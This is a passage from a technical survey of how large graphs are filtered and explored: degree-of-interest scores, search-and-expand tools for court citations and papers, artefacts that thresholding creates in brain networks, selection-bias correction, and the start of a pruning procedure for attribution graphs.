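Even then, the neighbourhoods may not meet before the display is full. If so, the software keeps growing the smallest neighbourhood until it reaches another, then adds the shortest chain of nodes between them as a "bridge". It repeats this until all the neighbourhoods are connected. A bridge node may have a very low score, since it is shown only because it connects neighbourhoods.

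### Networks that change over time

All the scores so far describe a graph at one moment. But in a network of co-authors, a user may care more about whose output suddenly rose than about who has the most papers. Abello and colleagues therefore give every node and edge a score between 0 and 1 at each point in time, and let users build the score from parts.

One part computes a number, such as the change in an author's publications since last year. Another converts that number into an interest score, for example with a curve that stays near 0 for small changes and rises to 1 for large ones. The user can then combine several of these scores. Taking the smallest requires an author to score well on all of them, taking the largest requires only one high score, and a weighted average lets high scores offset low ones.

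Scores can spread through time as well as along edges. Suppose an author scores 0.8 in 2007 and 0 in every other year, and the user lets interest halve with each year of distance. The author then scores 0.4 in 2006 and 2008, and 0.2 in 2005 and 2009. Without this spread, nodes would appear and disappear abruptly as the user stepped through the years. However, an author may appear in 2006 because of something that happened in 2007. Abello and colleagues let users set the spread separately for the years before and after an event, so a user can turn off the spread to earlier years.

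### The problem of famous nodes

When a node's importance depends on its number of edges, the same few nodes tend to appear in every display. Van Ham and Perer noticed this in their court cases. The most cited case had over 3,600 citations, and some heavily cited cases about procedure kept appearing although they were of little legal interest.

They respond by capping the count at 1,600 citations, because they judged from the distribution of citations that any more added little information. A case with 3,600 citations therefore gets the same importance as one with 1,600. This is reasonable, but by their own figures a typical case has between 1 and 200 citations, so a procedural case at the cap still counts for at least eight times as much as most of the cases around it. The cap reduces the advantage of the largest hubs over other hubs but does little for an obscure case that happens to be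 exactly what the lawyer needs.

Müller, Ballweg and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance for Multi-Type Entity Graphs from Text Collections*, report a more extreme case from their earlier work on news articles. A score like van Ham and Perer's produced the same subgraph whatever focus node they chose. The importance term was probably so large that distance hardly mattered.

Müller and colleagues switched to scoring edges. An edge between two names scores higher if the names appear together often relative to how often each appears overall, which removes much of the advantage of famous names. On a graph of leaked US diplomatic cables, with about 120 edges for every node, this scoring produced stars, with the focus node in the middle and its neighbours around it. These displays hid how the neighbours were related to one another. The researchers then limited the number of edges shown per node, which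 left room for nodes further out.

A good score should not always penalise hubs. A Supreme Court ruling with thousands of citations may be the precedent that governs a case, and in van Ham and Perer's legal example, the importance term brought up a landmark discrimination ruling that the focus case didn't cite directly. In the graph of web names, however, a connection through a person with thousands of contacts is usually a coincidence. The software can't determine from the graph alone whether a node's high degree is good evidence of relevance or just noise.

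### Who sets the weights?

The terms of a score are in different units, so someone has to decide, for example, how many citations are worth one step of distance. May and colleagues make this decision explicit by giving importance, the user's interest and distance a weight each. A formula with no written weights still weights its terms implicitly. When Abello and colleagues rewrote Furnas's tree formula with each term on a scale from 0 to 1, importance had a weight of one third and distance two thirds, because two leaves can be twice as far from each other as either is from the root.

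Changing a weight can replace half the displayed nodes. In the six-node example without diffusion, greedy growth returned y, a, c and f. If the penalty per step is 3 instead of 1, c scores −3 and b scores −2, so the procedure adds b after a, finds d behind b, and returns y, a, b and d. Few users would predict from the setting that a heavier penalty on distance would lead to the important node, d. It does so because the procedure now explores both arms before going far along either.

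Designers mostly choose the weights by judgement. Van Ham and Perer say that neither of them is a legal expert and that their choices seemed reasonable for a first test. Müller and colleagues let journalists mark each type of connection, such as person to person, as of normal, high or very high interest, which gives it a weight of 0, 0.05 or 0.25 respectively. The researchers found these values by trying them out and warn that other graphs may need different ones.

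Van Ham and Perer provide sliders that let users adjust the weights. Abello and colleagues let users rebuild the whole formula on the screen, because a user who sees only a combined score can't tell which term made it high. A node may score high because it is famous, because it matches the search or because it is next to the focus node. But Müller and colleagues considered this much control too demanding for journalists and replaced it with a small grid of preferences.

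van Ham and Perer think it unlikely that any single function is best for every subject and task. The user studies can't settle which function is best even for one task, because they didn't compare scores with each other. May and colleagues had 13 students look for paths in a graph of diseases and genes, and found them faster with labelled signposts to hidden regions than without, but the score was the same in both conditions. The six journalists who tried Müller and colleagues' tool liked it and would use it regularly, but they had only an hour with it and no alternative score to judge it against.

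These methods also require the user to have a starting node, except for the scores of Abello and colleagues, which can rank authors by their publications alone. The fraud analyst starts with an account number, but a lawyer searching 300,000 court cases may know only a few words that the right case is likely to contain.

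## What does a user gain or lose by starting from a search and expanding?

Van Ham and Perer designed their court-citation tool for situations like that of a lawyer who remembers only a few words of the right case. The lawyer can start by searching for those words, whereas the traditional way to explore a dataset on screen was to begin with an overview, zoom in and then ask for details.

### A session with the court citations

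In one session, a legal analyst searches for "religion AND discrimination". After about 15 seconds, the server returns a table of matching cases. Each row gives a few facts about a case and the size of the subgraph around it, so the analyst can skip cases that have no links to follow.

The analyst drags a 1980 decision, *Miller v. Texas State Board of Barber Examiners*, onto the canvas, which makes it the focus node. Within about three seconds, the server selects a connected subgraph around it by degree of interest, and the browser draws the result. Larger nodes have higher scores, and a blue halo marks the cases that match the search. The picture includes three relevant Supreme Court rulings. The importance term brought in one of them, the landmark *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, even though it doesn't match the search terms or link directly to the focus case.

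A picture of every case within two steps of Miller would have had 2,345 nodes and 2,847 edges. It would not have been especially dense, since connecting that many nodes takes at least 2,344 edges, but the analyst would have had more than two thousand cases to look through.

To see more, the analyst clicks on a node, and the tool adds the N hidden neighbours with the highest scores. Another click on the same node adds the next N. If a click added all the neighbours, one click on the most cited case in the database would add over 3,600 nodes. The tool computes the new layout from the old one and moves the nodes smoothly to their new positions.

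The user also needs some idea of what a click would bring in, so the tool provides several cues:

- Fading edges start at a visible node and trail off towards a hidden one. The layout reserves a position for the hidden node, so fading edges that lead to the same node point to the same spot. There is a maximum number of fading edges per node, because some nodes have far too many to draw.
- A number on each node gives its exact count of neighbours.
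- Highlighted edges suggest the most promising directions, usually fewer than five. These suggestions tend to stay the same as the user explores, because newly reached nodes are further from the focus node and lose points for it.

In the Miller session, three highlighted edges pointed to one spot. The analyst expanded them and found two more Supreme Court rulings on discrimination.

### What the surrounding cases revealed

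In another session, the analyst searched for "abortion" and opened the case of a man seeking asylum because of forced abortions in his home country. Oddly, the decision cited a ruling about illegal stock manipulation and explained the citation in one cryptic sentence. The graph showed two other abortion cases that cited the same ruling. After reading them, the analyst concluded that the connection was the question of how far government bodies can interpret the law and set rules retroactively. The analyst also found a separate cluster of abortion rulings with no direct link to the cluster containing these two cases.

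A third session began with a search for "evolution", meaning the biological theory. The analyst moved the sliders to give matching keywords more weight and distance less, sorted the results by date, and picked a recent case, *Rockstead v. Crystal Lake*. The graph contained a cluster of cases about evolution and creationism, but it was seven steps from the focus node. This distance led the analyst to look more closely at *Rockstead*, which mentioned the "evolution of common law" and had nothing to do with biology.

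Reading the case first would have revealed the same thing, but the graph gave the analyst a reason to doubt the search result, which a list of matches would not have done. That warning depended on the slider settings. With a heavier penalty on distance, the software might not have reached a cluster seven steps away, and the analyst would have seen only an ordinary group of court cases.

Van Ham and Perer call this evidence anecdotal and say that long-term field studies with real experts should confirm it. They doubt that an analyst with only text search would have made some of these discoveries, but nobody in the case study tried using text search alone.

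### Controlled studies

Several researchers have tested similar tools against an alternative. *TreePlus*, published by Lee and colleagues in 2006, lets a user grow a tree from one node and, on request, shows the edges that don't fit into the tree. In a study with 28 participants, it did better than a traditional graph interface on most of the six tasks, and most participants preferred it. Its advantage generally increased with the density of the graph. The study supports combining a tree layout with gradual growth, but it can't show how much the growth contributed, because a tree is easier to read than a tangled graph however the user arrives at it.

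In 2011 Chau, Kittur and colleagues described Apolo, a tool for exploring citations between scientific papers. They had watched six graduate students search for literature on unfamiliar topics. The students typically started from papers they knew, looked at what those papers cited and what cited them, and repeated the process with the new papers. Apolo supports this process and also lets users indicate what is relevant by creating groups, such as "information visualisation" and "collaborative search", and marking a few papers as examples of each. It then estimates how likely every other paper is to belong to each group.

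It does this with *belief propagation*, in which nodes repeatedly pass their estimates along the edges. Each example paper is given a 99 per cent probability of belonging to its group, and if there are two groups, the remaining papers start at 50 per cent. At the setting Chau and colleagues used, a paper linked to one example ends up at about 58 per cent if nothing else influences it. A paper linked to two examples from the same group ends up at about 65 per cent, and one two links away from a single example at about 51 per cent. Relevance therefore falls quickly with distance but increases when a paper is linked to several examples from the same group.

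The experiment had 12 participants, none of them familiar with research on user interfaces. Each had 25 minutes to find papers that could update two sections of a survey published in 2000. Some used Apolo, which started them at the survey in a graph of about 61,000 papers, and the rest used Google Scholar. Two experts, who mostly agreed with each other, judged which papers were relevant, and the Apolo users scored significantly higher.

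Chau and colleagues report p < 0.022 for a two-tailed test, but their t value of 2.32 with 9.7 degrees of freedom gives about 0.04, which is still below the usual limit of 0.05. The reported figure fits a one-tailed test. Both groups did well on the section about generating interfaces from models, where the papers tended to have "model" or "automatic" in their titles. This suggests that a plain search is good enough when the right words are obvious. The experiment can't separate the benefit of expansion from the benefits of the examples, the colours or starting with the survey paper.

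The best evidence on cues comes from *Dynamic Insets for Context-Aware Graph Navigation* (Ghani, Henry Riche and Elmqvist, 2011), which tested small windows around the edge of the screen, each showing an off-screen neighbour and its surroundings. It compared these with Bring & Go, a technique that temporarily pulls the neighbours close to the focus node but leaves their surroundings behind. Twelve people used both on small graphs in which a node labelled "cat" had 20 neighbours.

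People found which neighbour lay inside a small red circle 89 per cent faster with the previews than with Bring & Go, because they could see the answer without travelling to each neighbour. The previews were 44 per cent faster when the circle was too big for the preview windows and people had to zoom out inside them. But Bring & Go was 15 per cent faster when people had to count how many neighbours were vegetables, probably because it gathered all the labels in one place. All 12 participants preferred the previews.

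These graphs had only 101 nodes, and no task went more than one step from the starting node. The neighbours were also off screen, not removed by a score. The results still suggest that a fading edge or a bare number does little to help a user decide where to go next. For example, a count of 200 neighbours does little to show whether any of them is worth opening.

When suggesting neighbours, *Facets*, by Pienta, Kahng and colleagues, instead favours neighbourhoods that resemble what the user has already chosen to explore, and ones that are surprising. It measures surprise by comparing the distribution of values in a neighbourhood with the background distribution. It returned results in under 1.5 seconds on graphs with up to 5 million edges. Participants found it easy to learn and exciting to use, but this doesn't show that they found better answers.

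### The starting point and the order of clicks

Two people who explore the same graph can end up with different pictures even if they click on the same nodes. Suppose a fraud analyst's view contains accounts A and B, and clicking an account adds its two highest-scoring hidden neighbours. A's hidden neighbours are P, Q and R, with scores of 5, 4 and 3. B's are P, S and T, with scores of 5, 2 and 1.

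| Clicks | First click adds | Second click adds | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | P, Q | S, T | R |
| B, then A | P, S | Q, R | T |

P is a neighbour of both accounts, so the first click uses one of its two places on P, and the second reaches one node further down its own list. If R is the important account, an analyst who clicks on A first will miss it unless they click on A again.

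The starting node matters even more in a tree. *Juniper*, by Nobre, Streit and Lex, draws the selected subgraph as a *spanning tree*, which connects all the visible nodes but leaves out every edge that would close a loop. The earlier graph of five employees had the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and A–C. A tree that starts from A leaves out B–C, while a tree that starts from D leaves out A–B, one of the two strongest edges, and shows A and B as separate branches under C. If a node could go under either of two parents, the software puts it under the one it visits first, so the sorting order can also change the tree.

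Users can make another node the root, but Nobre and colleagues warn that this changes the layout drastically and can be disorienting. Their milder alternative keeps the root in place and attaches nearly all of a node's neighbours directly to that node.

The starting point of a search sometimes has too little effect on the result. Kochtchi, von Landesberger and Biemann (2014) found that famous nodes caused this problem in *Networks of Names*, a graph of almost 48,000 people and organisations from German newspapers. Searches for Angela Merkel, then the chancellor, and for the television entertainer Stefan Raab produced very similar pictures until the researchers scored edges instead of nodes. To make overlapping searches easier to compare, they also compute each name's initial position on the screen from its letters, so the same name always starts in the same place.

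Apolo and Facets learn from the user, so what they show also depends on the user's earlier choices. Chau and colleagues observe that people typically stop exploring when new information confirms what they already think, and they suggest that users can treat smaller and smaller colour changes as a sign that their groups have settled. But the colours depend on the examples that the user has marked. Someone who started in one part of a field may see the colours settle simply because the software keeps suggesting papers from that part.

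### What a missing line means

A missing line between two visible nodes means different things in different tools. Networks of Names draws every edge between the names it has selected, so a missing line means the data contain no such edge (unless the user has removed it). Juniper draws a tree, so it may leave out an existing edge that would close a loop. It therefore shows how many of each node's edges are hidden within the displayed subgraph and how many edges the node has in the full graph. From the first number, a user can tell that the picture omits connections between nodes already on the screen.

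Missing nodes can also make two nodes look further apart than they are. Two court cases that are seven steps apart in a picture may be two steps apart in the full graph, through a case that the software didn't select. They can't be further apart than the picture shows, because every visible path also exists in the full graph. If the analyst in the evolution session counted the seven steps on the screen, the true distance could have been shorter.

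It can also be hard to find one particular link. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a famous ruling and an obscure case are connected. If the ruling has 3,600 neighbours, each click adds ten, and the obscure case ranks last, the lawyer would have to click 360 times. Van Ham and Perer acknowledge this problem and propose letting users search for connections to a specific case. Juniper solves it more directly with a table. The user can add a column for any node, even one outside the tree, and see which visible nodes it is connected to.

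### Which questions suit this approach

Starting from a search suits people like the fraud analyst and the programmer, who have questions about a known item and its surroundings. Nobre and colleagues classed five of the nine kinds of graph task in an existing list as local: finding neighbours, finding nodes within reach, finding common connections, following a path and returning to a node. They also consider finding the shortest path between two nodes a local task. These tasks depend on details such as readable labels, which a picture of the whole graph has no room for.

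Expansion is a poor way to estimate the size of a graph, find its clusters or identify nodes whose removal would split it. When a view shows only a few related cases, the edge of a much larger group can look like a small cluster. Van Ham and Perer admit that users find it hard to orient themselves in the graph as a whole, and suggest labels that give the distance to well-known cases, like road signs.

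Outliers are also hard to identify, since a node is unusual only in comparison with the rest. If the score favours highly cited cases, the view will contain too many of them, and a user who judges by the screen will overestimate how often courts cite a typical case. A chart of citation counts for the whole database would be more reliable than expanding more nodes.

The approach is weakest for showing that something is absent. One visible path is enough to show that two accounts are connected, but to show that no third account links them, the fraud analyst would have to display every neighbour of one of the accounts, including those with low scores. A better option is to query the server, which holds the full graph and can search it without drawing anything. Even this may not be conclusive for an attribution graph, because some of the edges may never have been computed.

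## Can filtering create patterns that the data do not contain?

Filtering can produce a pattern that the user wrongly attributes to the data. This is the opposite of the mistake a user can make when exploring from a single node, which is to overlook a connection because part of it is hidden. Some scientists have dealt with false patterns from filtering for years because their measurements give a number for every pair of items. For example, a neuroscientist who correlates the activity of brain regions starts with a graph in which every region has an edge to every other, and has to remove most of those edges before the graph starts to look like a network.

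### Complex networks from simple data

Networks from different fields tend to have a few nodes with very many edges, many triangles (three nodes that are all neighbours) and short paths between most nodes. Researchers often take these features as signs of a complex system. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether applying a threshold to simple data could also produce these features.

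In their model, every pair of nodes has a weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two weights have a correlation of ρ if their pairs share a node and 0 if they don't. An edge exists wherever the weight is at least t. The following formula generates such weights:

X(i, j) = √ρ × (Z(i) + Z(j)) + √(1 − 2ρ) × Y(i, j)

Z is a random number for each node and Y is a random number for each pair of nodes, all independent and normally distributed. In a company, Z could stand for how sociable an employee is, and Y for how well two employees happen to get on. ρ can range from 0, where only Y matters and the result is an ordinary random graph, to 0.5, where only Z matters.

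The model has no teams and no hierarchy. If you add up all the weights of each node, the totals follow a bell curve. The number of edges per node after thresholding does not. Take 1,001 employees, a ρ of 0.25 and a threshold of about 2.33, which gives each employee 10 edges on average:

| Sociability, Z | Average weight with colleagues | Expected edges |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
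| 2 | 1 | 63 |

The average weight rises in equal steps, but the most sociable of these employees has over 17 times as many edges as the one in the middle, so this person looks like a hub on the screen.

Cantwell and colleagues found that thresholding their data produced all three of the features above. For large ρ, the distribution of edges per node was so broad that it could easily be mistaken for one associated with complex networks. There were orders of magnitude more triangles than in a random graph. Paths were also short. At a ρ of 0.5, any two connected nodes are at most two steps apart, because the node with the highest Z is a neighbour of every other node that has any edges.

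But the model doesn't produce communities, and its *clustering*, the probability that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other, falls towards zero as the network grows. This happens even when the number of triangles per node keeps rising, because the number of pairs of neighbours rises faster.

The researchers also fitted the model to three real networks: friendships among 2,587 high-school students, co-authorship among 16,726 scientists, and interactions between 6,327 proteins. They chose t and ρ to match the mean and variance of the number of edges per node. The model then roughly reproduced the shape of each network's distribution of edges per node, but it generally produced too little clustering. Hubs alone are therefore weak evidence of an interesting mechanism if the network comes from thresholded data, although these fits don't show that a threshold created the hubs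 in the real networks. Strong clustering in a large network is harder to explain by thresholding.

### Why correlations form triangles

Cantwell and colleagues note that their model doesn't apply directly to correlations, which constrain one another. Suppose that the activity of brain region A has a correlation of 0.9 with that of region B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C. The correlation between A and C then has a minimum:

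r(A, C) ≥ r(A, B) × r(B, C) − √[(1 − r(A, B)²) × (1 − r(B, C)²)] = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, software that draws an edge for every correlation above 0.6 will always connect all three in a triangle. Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of an angle. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, so A and C can be at most about 52 degrees apart, which makes their correlation at least about 0.62.

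The third edge is correct in that A and C do correlate, but it would be a mistake to count it as a separate discovery or to conclude that A and C interact directly. If A affects C only through B, and the effects are linear, the correlation between A and C will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The graph will then show a triangle at a threshold of 0.6 and a chain at 0.85.

The constraint weakens quickly for lower correlations. If A–B and B–C are both 0.7, the minimum for A–C is −0.02, so a third edge is no longer guaranteed. It's still more likely than in a random graph, where two edges don't affect the probability of the third. A random graph is therefore too weak a baseline for a correlation network, which tends to have more triangles regardless of what the brain is doing.

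### Fixed threshold or fixed density?

Brain scans show how much the choice of threshold can matter. In functional MRI, a scanner records a signal from each brain region over several minutes, and researchers use the correlation between two regions' signals as the weight of the edge between them. *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013), a review, sorts most thresholding methods into three categories: keeping every edge above a fixed value, fixing the average degree, and fixing the *density*, the share of all possible edges that the network contains. The last two are equivalent if all the networks have the same number of nodes. The review found no consensus on the best method.

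A fixed threshold leaves different people's networks with different numbers of edges. Teaching slides from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping show one subject left with seven edges and another with three. Almost any measure of the two networks will differ, simply because one has more edges.

Changing the threshold can even reverse the difference between two people. Suppose one person's edges have weights of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and another's are all 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the first person has two edges and the second has four. At 0.6, the first still has two and the second has none. Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015) report in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds* that group differences in brain data can reverse in this way. They found that network measures were unstable across fixed weight thresholds and more stable when they kept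 a fixed share of the edges.

Keeping a fixed share of edges also has a problem, which *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks* (van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues, 2017) examines. With 68 brain regions there are 2,278 pairs, so keeping the strongest 10 per cent leaves each person's network with about 228 edges. If a patient's correlations are weaker overall, the software has to accept lower correlations to reach that number.

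Lower correlations are less reliable. With 100 independent measurements, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.04 if the true value is 0.8 and about 0.10 if it is 0.2. The patient's network therefore probably contains more edges produced by noise. Noise can connect any two regions, including distant ones, so these edges act as shortcuts. They shorten the paths between regions, which raises the network's *global efficiency*, and they reduce its clustering. A researcher may then report that the patient's brain has a more random organisation, when the underlying difference is that the correlations are weaker.

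van den Heuvel and colleagues used scans of 48 people with schizophrenia and 44 controls, 190 people with ADHD and 330 controls, and 42 people with autism and 37 controls. They also used recordings of electrical activity (EEG) from 12 autistic children and 19 controls. Across real and artificial datasets, they found that lower overall connectivity in one group most often led to differences in efficiency and clustering.

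In their most convincing test, they grouped 466 healthy people only by the overall strength of their correlations. The groups differed in much the same way as patients and controls typically do in published studies, and the size of the difference depended on the gap in correlation strength between the groups. This shows that a study can get a typical "patient" result without any illness, although it doesn't rule out that people with weaker connectivity also have differently organised brains.

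Lower overall strength doesn't always cause the problem. Van den Heuvel and colleagues give the example of two small networks, one with edge weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the other with 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Keeping the strongest half of the edges leaves 0.9 and 0.8 in both. The problem arises only if the edges that survive the threshold are weaker, and the researchers confirmed that they were in their datasets.

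These findings are compatible with those of Garrison and colleagues, because a measure can be stable across thresholds and still be wrong. A bias in the same direction at every density will also look stable. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, a study of psychosis, repeated its analysis while keeping from 1 to 10 per cent of the connections. It argued that overall connectivity could not cause group differences, since everyone had the same number of edges. Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that it still can, and recommend that researchers also examine and report overall connectivity.

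Repeating an analysis at several thresholds does protect against a different danger, that a result depends on one lucky choice. *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters* reports that the threshold can determine whether a difference between groups appears at all, so some researchers check a range of values. *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility*, for example, used densities of 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent, with 15 as the main setting. *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias* (2015) turns this into a statistical test for effects that persist over a run of neighbouring thresholds.

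### When weak edges matter little

Some networks are much less sensitive. Diffusion MRI follows the movement of water in the brain to estimate the paths of nerve fibres, and an edge's weight can be the number of reconstructed fibres between two regions. *Small Worldness in Dense and Weighted Connectomes* used ten scans of one person and raised the threshold from 0 to 125 fibres. This removed roughly two fifths of the edges, reducing the density from about 51 to 30 per cent. The best-connected region, in the left parietal lobe, fell from an average of 56.8 edges to 41.6, but the regions with the most edges were the same at every threshold. Because the study covered only one person, it did not test whether a difference between patients and controls would be equally robust.

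One reason for such results is that weak edges may carry very little of the total weight. Suppose a region has five edges with fibre counts of 1,000, 500, 10, 5 and 5. Removing the three weakest takes away 60 per cent of the edges but only 1.3 per cent of the weight. If the region instead has correlations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, removing the three weakest takes away 45 per cent of the weight.

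The effect of a threshold also depends on the measure. Removing weak edges would barely change a measure based on total weight in the fibre example. In both examples, it could greatly change a measure that treats every edge as one step, because a weak edge may be the only shortcut between two distant regions. So a threshold is fairly safe for ranking the strongest nodes in a network with very uneven weights, but much less safe for comparing path lengths between people whose weights differ overall.

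Researchers also disagree about what weak edges represent. *Mapping Structural Connectivity Using Diffusion MRI*, a review, says that researchers commonly remove them because they are more likely to be errors, but notes that they often belong to long pathways and that other work has found them important for the diversity of brain activity. The review also rejects the argument that researchers should remove edges because some measures only work on sparse networks. In *Resolving Anatomical and Functional Structure in Human Brain Organization*, the strongest connections formed clearer communities than the weakest, but even the weakest had some modular structure, which would be surprising if they were pure noise.

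### Judging each edge by its own node

A single threshold for US air traffic, like the fraud analyst's slider, applies the same rule everywhere. A minimum number of passengers that thins out the routes around Atlanta may remove every route in rural Alaska. In *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) proposed the *disparity filter*, which compares each edge with the other edges of the same node.

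Let k be a node's number of neighbours, and let p be the share of the node's total weight that belongs to one particular edge. The filter asks how surprising p would be if the node had divided its weight among its k edges at random, like a stick broken at k − 1 random points. The probability of a piece at least as large as p is

α(i, j) = 1 − (k − 1) ∫₀^p (1 − x)^(k−2) dx = (1 − p)^(k−1)

The software keeps the edge if this probability is below a chosen level for at least one of its two nodes. For a node with ten neighbours, an edge with 30 per cent of the weight has a probability of 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, and passes at a level of 0.05. An edge with 20 per cent has a probability of about 0.13 and needs to pass at its other end. The share required depends strongly on the number of neighbours:

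| Neighbours, k | Share of the node's weight needed at a level of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 100 | 3% |

Serrano and colleagues tried the filter on 1,078 US airports with 11,890 routes, weighted by passengers in 2006. At a level of 0.05, it kept 17 per cent of the routes but 83 per cent of the traffic and 66 per cent of the airports. A global threshold lost most of the airports when it kept a similar amount of traffic or a similar number of routes. On a food web from Florida Bay, the filter at the same level kept 16 per cent of the links and 97 per cent of the nodes.

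This is a clear improvement if the goal is to keep small nodes. But the filter is biased towards nodes whose weight is spread unevenly across their edges. In a team of 11 people where every pair exchanges 1,000 emails and nobody writes to anyone outside, each person has ten neighbours. Each edge has 10 per cent of that person's weight, which gives a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. At a level of 0.05, the filter removes all 55 edges, and the closest team in the company disappears from the graph. But if an employee sent six emails to one colleague and one each to four others, the filter keeps the edge with six, since 0.4⁴ is about 0.026. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the method is meant for networks with very uneven weights.

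The filter may also exaggerate star-shaped patterns, in which many small airports connect to one hub. If a small airport sends most of its passengers to one hub, the filter readily keeps that route but tends to remove the airport's lesser routes to other small airports. At a level of 0.003, the researchers' map shows stars most clearly in Alaska. These probably reflect how people there really travel, but a reader of the map can't tell how many routes between the small airports are missing.

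In the full airport network, the number of routes per airport doesn't follow a power law, a particular kind of long-tailed distribution. A clear power law appeared as the filter became stricter. Serrano and colleagues say that the filter "reveals" it, but one could equally say that the filter created it. Cantwell and colleagues applied the disparity filter to an adapted version of their own simple data, and higher correlations again produced a wider spread in the number of edges per node. A local rule therefore doesn't prevent the kind of artefact they found with a global one.

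Some rules distort the graph in the opposite direction. A *maximum spanning tree* is the spanning tree with the largest total weight. For the chain of brain regions with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, it would correctly leave out the edge between A and C. But it would leave out that edge even if the two regions did interact directly, because a tree can't contain a triangle. For the same reason, the measured clustering of such a tree is zero for every dataset.

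### What happens to the other variables

A filter can change the mix of nodes as well as the edges, and the user may not notice if the affected attribute isn't on the screen. If the fraud analyst keeps only accounts with large payments, the remaining accounts will probably include a higher share of companies. A user who then finds that most suspicious accounts belong to companies may be seeing mostly the effect of the filter.

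A degree-of-interest score can even create a correlation. Suppose that the score is importance minus distance and the threshold is 1. A node one step away then needs an importance of 2, and a node five steps away needs 6. Even if importance and distance are unrelated in the full graph, the distant nodes on the screen will all be important. A user could easily conclude that importance increases with distance from the focus node. (The same caution applies to a circuit graph, since a score decides which of its nodes are visible.)

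Gotz, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem for tables of medical data in *Adaptive Contextualization Methods for Combating Selection Bias during High-Dimensional Visualization*. Their method tracks each group of patients a user creates and measures how far the group's other variables have shifted from those of the starting group. A 2017 announcement from their laboratory, VACLab, *New Article in ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems (ACM TIIS)*, describes an "initial evaluation" with one use case and analysts from a cancer-surveillance team.

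In a later version, Borland, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data*, measure the change in each variable with the *Hellinger distance*:

H(P, Q) = √[ ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of patients with the i-th value of the variable in the two groups. The distance is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they differ as much as possible.

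In their example, a user starts with 1,732 hospital patients diagnosed with pain and filters for obesity, which leaves 227. The share with sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, rises from 29 to 59 per cent, a Hellinger distance of about 0.22. If the user then compared how well a drug works in obese and non-obese patients, sleep apnoea could account for part of the difference. The software shows all the user's groups as a tree and colours each by its average distance from the starting group. The average excludes the filtered variable, because the user intended that change. The software also lists the variables that changed most.

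An average over so many variables can hide a large change in one of them. The smallest of 12 test queries returned 11,753 different kinds of diagnosis and procedure, and a filter may hardly affect most of them. The list is therefore more informative than the colour, but the user has to open it.

Borland and colleagues interviewed three medical researchers after a demonstration. All three considered selection bias relevant to their work, and their comments were mostly positive, although they said the system required training. They also asked how much bias is too much, which the software didn't indicate. The interviews show that experts see a use for such warnings, but not that the warnings lead people to draw fewer false conclusions.

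### Correcting the shift

A user who sees a warning could still do little about it except change the filter or collect new data. Borland, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting*, therefore added a correction like the one pollsters use when their sample contains too few young voters. The user selects a few variables, and the software divides the patients into subgroups by those variables. Each patient in subgroup i then gets the weight

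wᵢ = (Bᵢ / B) / (Fᵢ / F)

where B and F are the sizes of the starting group and the filtered group, and Bᵢ and Fᵢ are the sizes of the subgroup in each. In the obesity example, a patient with sleep apnoea would count as 0.49 of a patient and one without it as 1.72. The weighted share with sleep apnoea would then be 29 per cent, as in the starting group. A slider lets the user apply the correction partly or fully.

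The researchers demonstrate this with a search for risk factors for opioid abuse or addiction after a hospital stay. The user filters for women and then for nicotine dependence, and notices that the remaining group has too many patients with lower respiratory diseases. Reweighting for these diseases lowers the correlation between heart failure and opioid disorders from over 0.2 to about 0.18. The change is small, but heart failure no longer stands out from the other risk factors.

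The correction to 0.18 makes sense if the user wants to generalise to the starting group. It may be wrong for a user who wants to know about women with nicotine dependence, because it removes the influence of respiratory disease, which may be a real feature of that group.

Reweighting also becomes unreliable when a few patients have to stand in for many. The software calculates a "danger score" from a chi-square test, which compares the sizes of the subgroups with those expected by chance, and warns the user when the score exceeds 50, a limit the researchers set by experiment. If the starting group has subgroups of 100, 200, 300 and 400 patients and the filtered group has 0, 200, 300 and 400, the score is 85.6. If the filtered group has only 0, 2, 3 and 4 patients, the score is 0.06, because such a small group could easily contain nobody from the first subgroup by chance. A low score therefore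 doesn't mean that the corrected numbers are precise, since in this case they would rest on only nine patients.

Three health professionals interviewed after a demonstration also liked this system. But two of them tended to treat the danger score as a yes or no, and the three disagreed about whether the software should block a dangerous correction or only warn about it. Borland and colleagues caution that users could misread the display or apply unsuitable weights, and so introduce new errors.

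Weighting can't restore a subgroup that the filter has removed completely. The formula would have to divide by zero, so the software ignores the missing subgroup and rescales the others. This happens in the degree-of-interest example, where the screen shows no distant nodes of low importance. To find out whether importance increases with distance, the software has to go back to the full graph and count the hidden nodes.

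## How is a circuit graph cut down to a readable size?

Attribution graphs are also filtered before anyone reads them. Ameisen and colleagues published their pruning procedure with the graphs, and several later tools build on it. The procedure removes nodes, then edges. Both steps use a node's *influence*, the summed strength of all paths from that node to the output.

### From edge weights to influence

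The procedure has six steps:

1. Drop the sign of every edge weight, so that −0.6 becomes 0.6.
2. Divide each edge by the total of all edges into the same node. Every node's inputs now add up to 1, and each edge is a share of its target's input.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to get the strength of that path, then add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output. The sum is the node's influence.
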